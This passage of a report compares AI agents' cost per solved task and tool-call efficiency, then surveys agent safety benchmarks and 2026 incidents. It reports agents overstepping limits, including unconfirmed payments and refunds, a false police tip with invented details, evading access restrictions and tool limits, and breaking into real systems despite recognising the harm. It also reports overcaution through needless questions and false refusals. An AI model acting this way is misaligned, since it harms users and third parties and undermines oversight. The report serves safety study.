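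### Cost per solved task

A matched comparison leaves out failures, but the customer pays for those too. A simple way to include them is

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

Xu and Wu's tests show how a small model can outperform a large one on this measure. The small model was GPT-5.4-mini, the large one was GPT-5.5, and both received the full guidance.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
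| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per task | 47,529 | 41,532 |
| Success rate | 42.5% | 64.2% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.0062 | $0.0406 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.0146 | $0.0632 |

The large model used slightly fewer tokens and solved 50% more tasks, but each solved task cost more than four times as much because its price per token was much higher.

Cost per solved task does not account for the tasks each model failed to solve, which were 57.5% of the total for the small model and 35.8% for the large one. If a program can check the answers reliably and at almost no cost, a customer can try the small model first and send only its failures to the large one. This would cost about $0.0295 per task, 27% less than always using the large model, and should solve at least as many tasks.

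A cheaper model's advantage shrinks when its success rate drops sharply. Haiku and Opus show this on the two kinds of TAE-Bench task.

| | Routine tasks | Strategy tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku: success rate | 77.7% | 25.6% |
| Opus: success rate | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Haiku: tokens per attempt | 1.09 million | 3.21 million |
| Opus: tokens per attempt | 0.74 million | 2.46 million |
| Haiku: tokens per solved task | 1.40 million | 12.5 million |
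| Opus: tokens per solved task | 0.85 million | 4.07 million |

On routine tasks, Haiku costs less than Opus per solved task if its average price per token is below 60% of Opus's. On strategy tasks, its price must be below 32% of Opus's. At a standard input price of $1 per million tokens and the same share of cached text as before, Haiku would cost less per solved task on routine tasks ($0.22 against $0.37) and more on strategy tasks ($1.97 against $1.79).

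### Paying for reliability

Many users need an agent that succeeds every time. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each model three times on 161 office and service tasks, such as scheduling and retrieving data across several applications. They divided the total cost of the three runs by the number of tasks the model solved all three times.

| Model | Cost per run | Calls per run | Seconds per run | Solved all three times | Cost per task solved all three times |
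| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 10.1 | 67 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 14.3 | 204 | 42.2% | $0.50 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 13.4 | 53 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 12.9 | 86 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 14.0 | 189 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 18.1 | 137 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 11.6 | 86 | 55.9% | $2.74 |

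The three models that cost least per run were still much cheaper than the others once failures were counted. DeepSeek used about twice as many tokens per run as Opus but cost a ninth as much. The order changed among the most expensive models, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less per run than Opus but 1–3% more per task solved all three times. Newer models and prices may have changed those small gaps.

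The number of calls did not predict cost well. DeepSeek and Opus made almost the same number of calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer than either but had the highest cost per task solved all three times.

Extra calls can also be worthwhile. When Ye and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget from low to high, its calls per run rose from 5.9 to 11.6, and the share of tasks it solved all three times rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. The same change raised GPT-5.4's calls from 12.5 to 18.1, but its share of solved tasks rose by only 2.4 points. Both models made more calls when they thought more.

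### Waiting and checking

Each round has to finish before the next can start, so extra rounds add time. Calls within a round can run in parallel if the harness allows it, so an agent that batches its calls may finish sooner even if it makes more of them. But the speed of the model matters as much as the number of steps. In the Claw-Eval results, GLM 5 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.6 made about the same number of calls, yet GLM finished in 53 seconds and Opus in 189.

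If someone earning $30 an hour waits for Opus, the 189 seconds cost $1.58, two and a half times the price of the run. If the agent works in the background, the delay may cost nothing.

Checking the answers can matter even more. If checking one answer costs k, the formula becomes

cost per solved task = (cost per attempt + k) / success rate

GPT-5.5 becomes cheaper than GPT-5.4-mini once k is above about 6 cents, or seven seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour. With a one-minute check, each solved task costs $1.19 with the small model and $0.84 with the large one. A small model's low price is therefore most useful for work that a program can check, such as code with good tests.

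The small model saves 3.4 cents per attempt but produces 21.7 more wrong answers per 100 attempts. Without the check, it saves money overall only if an unnoticed wrong answer costs less than about 16 cents.

Having another language model check the work costs less than paying a person, but the model can miss serious problems. Ye and colleagues gave a model the full record of each run and the code that defined the grading rules. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their combination of fixed rules and model judgments had caught. It missed a smaller share of the failures to recover from tool errors, 15 of 118.

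### Where the money goes in long runs

Failed runs use a large share of the tokens because they are long. The median TAE-Bench model took 2.08 times as many rounds when it failed as when it succeeded. If token use grows as the number of rounds to the power of 1.67, that means about 3.4 times as many tokens. Kimi-K3 failed 31.4% of the tasks and used 77.0% of its tokens on them. For the newer Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the figures were 15.2% and 44.3%. On 25 tasks that both models failed, Kimi-K3 took almost twice as many rounds as Kimi-K3.1-Pro (101 against 53) and used almost four times as many tokens (20.1 million against 5.3 million), which is close to what the formula predicts for long runs.

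Spending more on the same problem doesn't reliably help either. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

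In TAE-Bench, repeated calls explained little of the gap between models. However, TAE-Bench counts only exact repeats, while Bai and colleagues counted any return to the same file. Some returns are necessary, for example to check an edit, so the count by Bai and colleagues probably overstates the waste.

All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed another 100. The models that used the most tokens on one set generally also used the most on the other, which suggests that heavy use depends partly on the model. The differences between models were larger on the problems they failed. GPT-5 used less than 0.5 million more tokens on the unsolved problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

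In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text cost the most in every phase of the work, even though each output token costs far more than a cached one. So a customer who wants to cut the bill should usually start by reducing the number of rounds and the length of tool results, rather than the model's written reasoning.

Agents are also poor at predicting how many tokens they will use. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to inspect a problem and estimate the tokens they would need, the estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. A limit that the harness enforces, like the forced answer after five useless searches, is a safer way to control token use than the model's own estimate.

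### Measuring whether a call is useful

Cutting calls saves money only if they are the right ones. In *Eta Given Delta*, Iskandar and Gamez (2026) define the usefulness of a call as the chance of solving the task with the call minus the chance without it. A run's tool efficiency is the share of its calls with positive usefulness. Measuring usefulness directly would require many reruns from each point in the run, so they had GPT-5.4 judge whether each call helped.

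In a test on 25 software faults, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro could consult error logs, developers' chat messages and a database of work tickets. A judge rated 82 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 204 calls to these sources as useful, and 32 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 104.

When the researchers removed the chat and the tickets, GPT-5.3-Codex made only 87 calls, 58 of them useful, and Gemini made 43, 23 of them useful. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nine tasks instead of eight, and Gemini solved nine both times. More than half of the original calls therefore depended on which tools the developer offered. The judge may be too harsh on some calls, though, since it often marked down searches that returned nothing, even though an empty result can rule out a place to look.

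### Training a model to make fewer calls

Developers can also train the model to waste fewer calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) first examined 221 runs on GAIA questions by Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Another language model judged that 68.0% of the calls could have been deleted or merged without losing evidence for the answer. It judged the calls in hindsight, so some of them may have been reasonable when the agent made them.

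At least one low-yield call appeared in 85.7% of the smaller model's runs and 80.2% of the larger one's. The most common problem was a call that returned nothing new. Runs with repeated calls or overlooked clues were less common but more often ended in a wrong answer.

A simple remedy is to reward a model for giving the right answer in as few calls as possible. OTC-PO, an earlier training method, compares each attempt at a question with the correct attempt in the same group that made the fewest calls. This target changes as the model does, and it drops to zero if one attempt happens to be right without any calls. Once every attempt makes zero calls, the group contains no examples of a tool helping.

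After 300 training steps with OTC-PO, the 27-billion-parameter model had almost stopped calling tools, averaging 0.01 calls per run. In a longer training run it stopped again, and its success rate on the training questions fell. The smaller models didn't collapse in this way.

CARE-PO instead sets a budget for each question before training, based on the essential steps in a known successful run. A right answer earns

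1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u))

where γ controls how strongly the reward depends on cost, and u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the agent never found. An exact repeat counts as two calls. With γ = 1, a budget of four calls and all the evidence found, a right answer earns 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four and 0.62 after eight. A right answer without any calls also earns 1.00, because the missing evidence cancels out the saving. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for evidence, but never more than 0.45, which is less than any right answer earns.

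The training also adds the known successful run to each group of attempts, so there is always an example of useful tool calls to compare with the model's own. A tag in the prompt sets the trained model's effort to low or high, and each tag has its own value of γ. The table shows success rates and average calls on 165 GAIA questions.

| Parameters | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
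| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

The OTC-PO result for the largest model comes from a version saved before the collapse. Before training, the largest model made the most calls on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if smaller models act more. However, these averages include failed runs.

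For the 9-billion-parameter model, low effort halved the number of rounds and cut the tokens read per question by 67%, from about 104,000 to 35,000. More than half of the saved calls came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer. Calls also fell, by 57.5%, on 37 questions that the model answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

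The training also removed some calls that the model needed. The judge classified 21% of the calls removed at low effort as necessary. On four other sets of questions, most of which required only two facts, the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort made 23% as many calls as before, and its accuracy fell on all four. On one of them, 2Wiki, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. The models with 4 and 27 billion parameters cut their calls less and showed no significant loss of accuracy on these questions.

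## What more action and less thought mean for safety

Quick trial and error is harmless with some tools and dangerous with others. An agent that opens the wrong file wastes one call, but if it deletes the wrong file, pays the wrong supplier or emails the wrong customer, it may not be able to undo the mistake with a later call.

### Actions that can't be undone

Kovalenko and Redchych sort tools into four types by what a call does, with a rule for each.

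| Type | What a call does | Examples | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure | Computes something from its inputs | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Search products, open an email | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected | Move a meeting, add to a cart | First read what is about to change |
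| Destructive | Makes a change that can't be taken back | Delete an event, send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Whether an action counts as destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the sender can't make the recipients unread it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar contrast between chatbots and agents, since a developer can filter out a chatbot's harmful sentence but not a payment an agent has already made.

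Repeating a call can also cause harm when the action takes effect each time. An agent that repeats a call to send an email sends a second copy, though canceling an order again changes nothing. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of runs where they couldn't tell whether the first attempt had worked or where the same request reached them twice, so the problem isn't limited to weak models.

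### More actions or riskier actions

A model that acts more and thinks less could cause more harm in two ways. It could take more actions, or each action could be more likely to do harm. If each of n actions has an independent chance p of doing harm, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.5% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 6.8% over 14 actions and 9.5% over 20. It is also 9.5% over 14 actions if each has a 0.71% chance of doing harm. Taking 43% more actions therefore raises the overall risk about as much as making each action 43% more likely to do harm.

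This calculation should include only actions that can do harm. If the six extra calls all open files, the risk stays at 6.8%. Most of the extra calls that MiMo-V2.6-Flash made in TAE-Bench ran Python code. That code might add up a column or overwrite a folder, so the number of calls alone is a poor measure of danger.

A model can also make fewer tool calls but riskier ones. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on office tasks and tested it on shopping tools it had never used. After training, it made 0.63 unnecessary calls per task, down from 0.86, and wrote about a third as much text. But it paid, canceled or refunded without asking 24 times over 547 tasks, up from 7 before training.

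Real risks aren't independent, either. If an agent wrongly believes that a folder contains only temporary files, every deletion in that folder may be a mistake. Risk also rises when an agent runs into a restriction and keeps trying, because the permitted route has failed and its next attempt is more likely to be something the user didn't allow. Suppose an ordinary action has a 0.5% risk of harm and an attempt to get around a restriction has a 5% risk. A run with 14 ordinary actions followed by six such attempts has a 31% chance of harm, compared with 9.5% for 20 ordinary actions.

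Clustering also changes which remedy works. If one run in ten gets blocked and all the risk is in those runs, at 5% per action, the average risk is still 0.5% per action. Stopping the agent as soon as it is blocked would remove almost all of the risk, while making fewer calls in the other nine runs would remove none.

Risk per action may also rise in longer runs. When *Computation, Not Memory* doubled the length of its file task, the share of Qwen3-8B's attempts that broke the lock rule rose from 22.8% to 28.5% without thinking, and from about 2% to 4.6% with thinking.

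### Safety benchmarks by model size

A good test of whether smaller models do more harm would count the side effects of models that differ only in size. None of the comparisons below does that.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closest for commercial models. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a customer's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also added an unrequested comment to a related support ticket.

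In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two emails with that subject. The agent should ask the user to clarify, so any change it makes before asking, such as forwarding one of the two emails, counts as unauthorized.

Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on clear ones. The table shows how many tasks had an unauthorized change for the three pairs from the same company.

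| Cheaper model | Clear tasks (of 156) | Ambiguous tasks (of 45) | More expensive model | Clear tasks (of 156) | Ambiguous tasks (of 45) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 15 | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 18 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 17 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 14 |

The cheaper GPT and Gemini models made more unauthorized changes than the expensive ones, but the cheaper Claude model made slightly fewer. The companies haven't published these models' sizes, and each model attempted each task only once.

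The gap is most striking for the GPT models. In 13 of the 20 clear tasks where GPT-5.4-mini made an unauthorized change, it also failed to do what the user wanted, so a matched comparison would leave out those 13 tasks.

Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety comes from acting less often. On 17.3% of the clear tasks, it asked an unnecessary question instead of acting, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. It completed 81.4% of the clear tasks, while Flash completed 94.2%.

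The results also depend on how the benchmark labels possible changes. Three people judged 106 of them without seeing the labels. They reached a clear majority on 78, and that majority matched the benchmark's label in 72 cases. They were divided or unsure about the remaining 28 changes.

Unauthorized changes in SABENCH may also cluster slightly within runs. The agents made 421 such changes in 337 of the 2,211 runs. If the changes had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 383 runs. The difference is modest, and it arises partly because some tasks are riskier than others.

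Kovalenko and Redchych tested two Qwen3 models of known size on the shopping tasks, before and after the same training on office tasks.

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before: tasks completed | 13% | 74% |
| Before: irreversible calls without confirmation | 1 | 7 |
| After: tasks completed | 54% | 83% |
| After: irreversible calls without confirmation | 45 | 24 |

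Before training, the smaller model seemed safer mainly because it got so little done. Once it could use the tools, it made almost twice as many unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds as the larger one. This is some evidence that small models are riskier per task, but the two models also come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference. After the same training, Phi-4-mini took 6 such actions and Falcon3-3B took 39, a gap too large for size to explain, since both have 3 to 4 billion parameters.

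Small models can also be too cautious. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Mini was more cautious than larger models in the same family, with a false-positive rate of 35% in a simplified setting. It also finds that explicit reasoning can make an agent less safe, possibly because training for complex planning weakens earlier safety training.

A model's generation may matter as much as its size. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

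### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Haiku wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description of the killer. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police learned of it from Anthropic in October.

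The harmful step took only one call, so a model that made half as many calls could still have taken it. This case therefore concerns how risky an action is rather than how many actions a model takes.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other kinds of cases, in which Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is where risks cluster.

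More capable models have caused more serious incidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

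Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

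Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that frontier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems during safety tests. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior, according to Fortune.

These incidents don't show a trend by size. Haiku was browsing ordinary web pages, while Mythos 5 had instructions to attack a network. The number of known cases also depends on how many runs each model has done and how thoroughly people have searched them. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins, and the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts.

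The incidents show that a capable model can still take harmful actions, even when it recognizes the danger. Anthropic found that when it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway.

### Written reasoning as a record for reviewers

A model that writes little reasoning before it acts leaves reviewers less to read. The reasoning comes before the tool call, so a person or program that reads it could stop a bad action in time, but only if the model acts on what it writes.

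In the file task, the model's actions followed its written reasoning, even when the researchers swapped in reasoning that contradicted the model's own history. *Computation, Not Memory* also found that when Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, its answers about whether a file was locked tended to reflect the old status after a change, and they poorly predicted what the model would do next. A reviewer therefore can't reliably make up for missing reasoning by asking the model what it believes. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) argues more generally that a model's judgment that an action is unsafe often fails to control what it does. It tested models of similar size, so it can't show whether smaller ones are worse.

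Long reasoning can still mislead a reviewer. In one of the four break-ins, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the targets as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else, according to SecurityWeek. A reviewer who relied on that text would have thought the agent had permission for what it was doing. Someone who knew that the machine was online could have spotted the false assumption. The reasoning was more useful for explaining the mistake than for detecting it. People who can't see the reasoning, such as OpenAI's customers, can't use it for either purpose.

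An agent's actions leave a record separate from its reasoning. Ye and colleagues recorded each agent's tool calls, the logs of the services it used and the final state of its files. They wrote 125 rules about forbidden actions for 86 tasks, and an agent that broke even one scored zero for the whole run, however good its result was. These checks work equally well for an agent that writes no reasoning. SABENCH relies on the same kind of record.

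An action log can't show why an agent did something. It shows which of Alice's two emails the agent forwarded, but not whether the agent noticed the other one. The log may also reveal a problem too late to prevent it, unless something checks each call before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

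### What safeguards cost

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two simple safeguards on 115 of its riskier tasks. The first was an instruction for the agent to ask before changing anything outside the organization or anything the user hadn't named. The second was an instruction to list all its intended changes before making any.

| Model | Unauthorized changes: no safeguard | Asking first | Listing changes | Tasks completed: no safeguard | Asking first | Listing changes |
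| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 93.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% | 95.7% |

Asking before acting cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the overall completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. The 45 ambiguous tasks always count as completed, so the overall rate understates the loss on the 70 clear tasks, where completion fell by 21 to 27 points.

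In practice, part of that loss would only be a delay. The test ended when the agent asked a question, whereas a real user could answer and let it continue. But if answering takes ten seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour, each question costs about 8 cents, twice as much as an entire attempt by GPT-5.5 in the cost comparison above. Users who get many needless questions may also start approving everything without reading it.

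Unauthorized changes still occurred in 5–12% of runs with an instruction in the prompt to ask first. A harness can block an irreversible call until the user approves it. This should work more reliably than the instruction, just as the enforced stopping rule worked better than the written one. The user still has to notice if the proposed action is wrong.

Having the agent list its changes before making them lowered completion by only 2 to 7 points, but it clearly reduced unauthorized changes only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The agent writes the list itself, so if it has misunderstood the request, the list will probably contain the same mistake. A trial run, in which the agent works on a copy of the data and a person or program inspects the result, could catch more mistakes. But someone has to build and maintain the copy, and a trial run can't show how a customer will react to an email.

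A limit on the total number of calls is easy to enforce but imprecise. In the earlier example, a limit of 14 calls instead of 20 lowers the risk from 9.5% to 6.8%, but it also ends every task that needs a fifteenth call, possibly halfway through a set of related changes. A limit that applies only to irreversible calls, or that stops the agent after it has been blocked, interferes less because the agent can still read as much as it needs. Neither of these narrower limits would have stopped Haiku's false tip, which was a single submission.

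A simpler way to reduce repeated writes is for the harness to attach a unique code to each request, so that the receiving service can recognize and ignore duplicates. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, such codes cut the rate of repeated writes in Li's study from 28% to 4%, but the service has to support them.

Developers can also let a small model do the reading and pass irreversible steps to a larger one. The larger model has to read the context from scratch, because it can't use the smaller model's cache. At Claude Opus 5.5's standard input price of $4 per million tokens, reading 30,000 tokens of context costs 12 cents per handover, not counting output. Passing a short summary instead would cost less but might leave out the detail that shows the action is wrong.

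The SABENCH pairs suggest that a handover like this could help with the GPT and Gemini models but not with the Claude pair, so developers should choose the second model by its measured error rate rather than its size or price. None of these benchmarks tested such a handover. Making the small model think before each irreversible step may be a cheaper alternative, given how much thinking reduced rule-breaking in the file task.

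A safeguard that applies only to risky steps requires knowing which steps are risky. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only hints. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools that found these labels are common but too coarse to show what a call does. Until the labels improve, a developer has to classify the tools by hand, which is quick for 18 office tools but much harder for a tool that can run any code.
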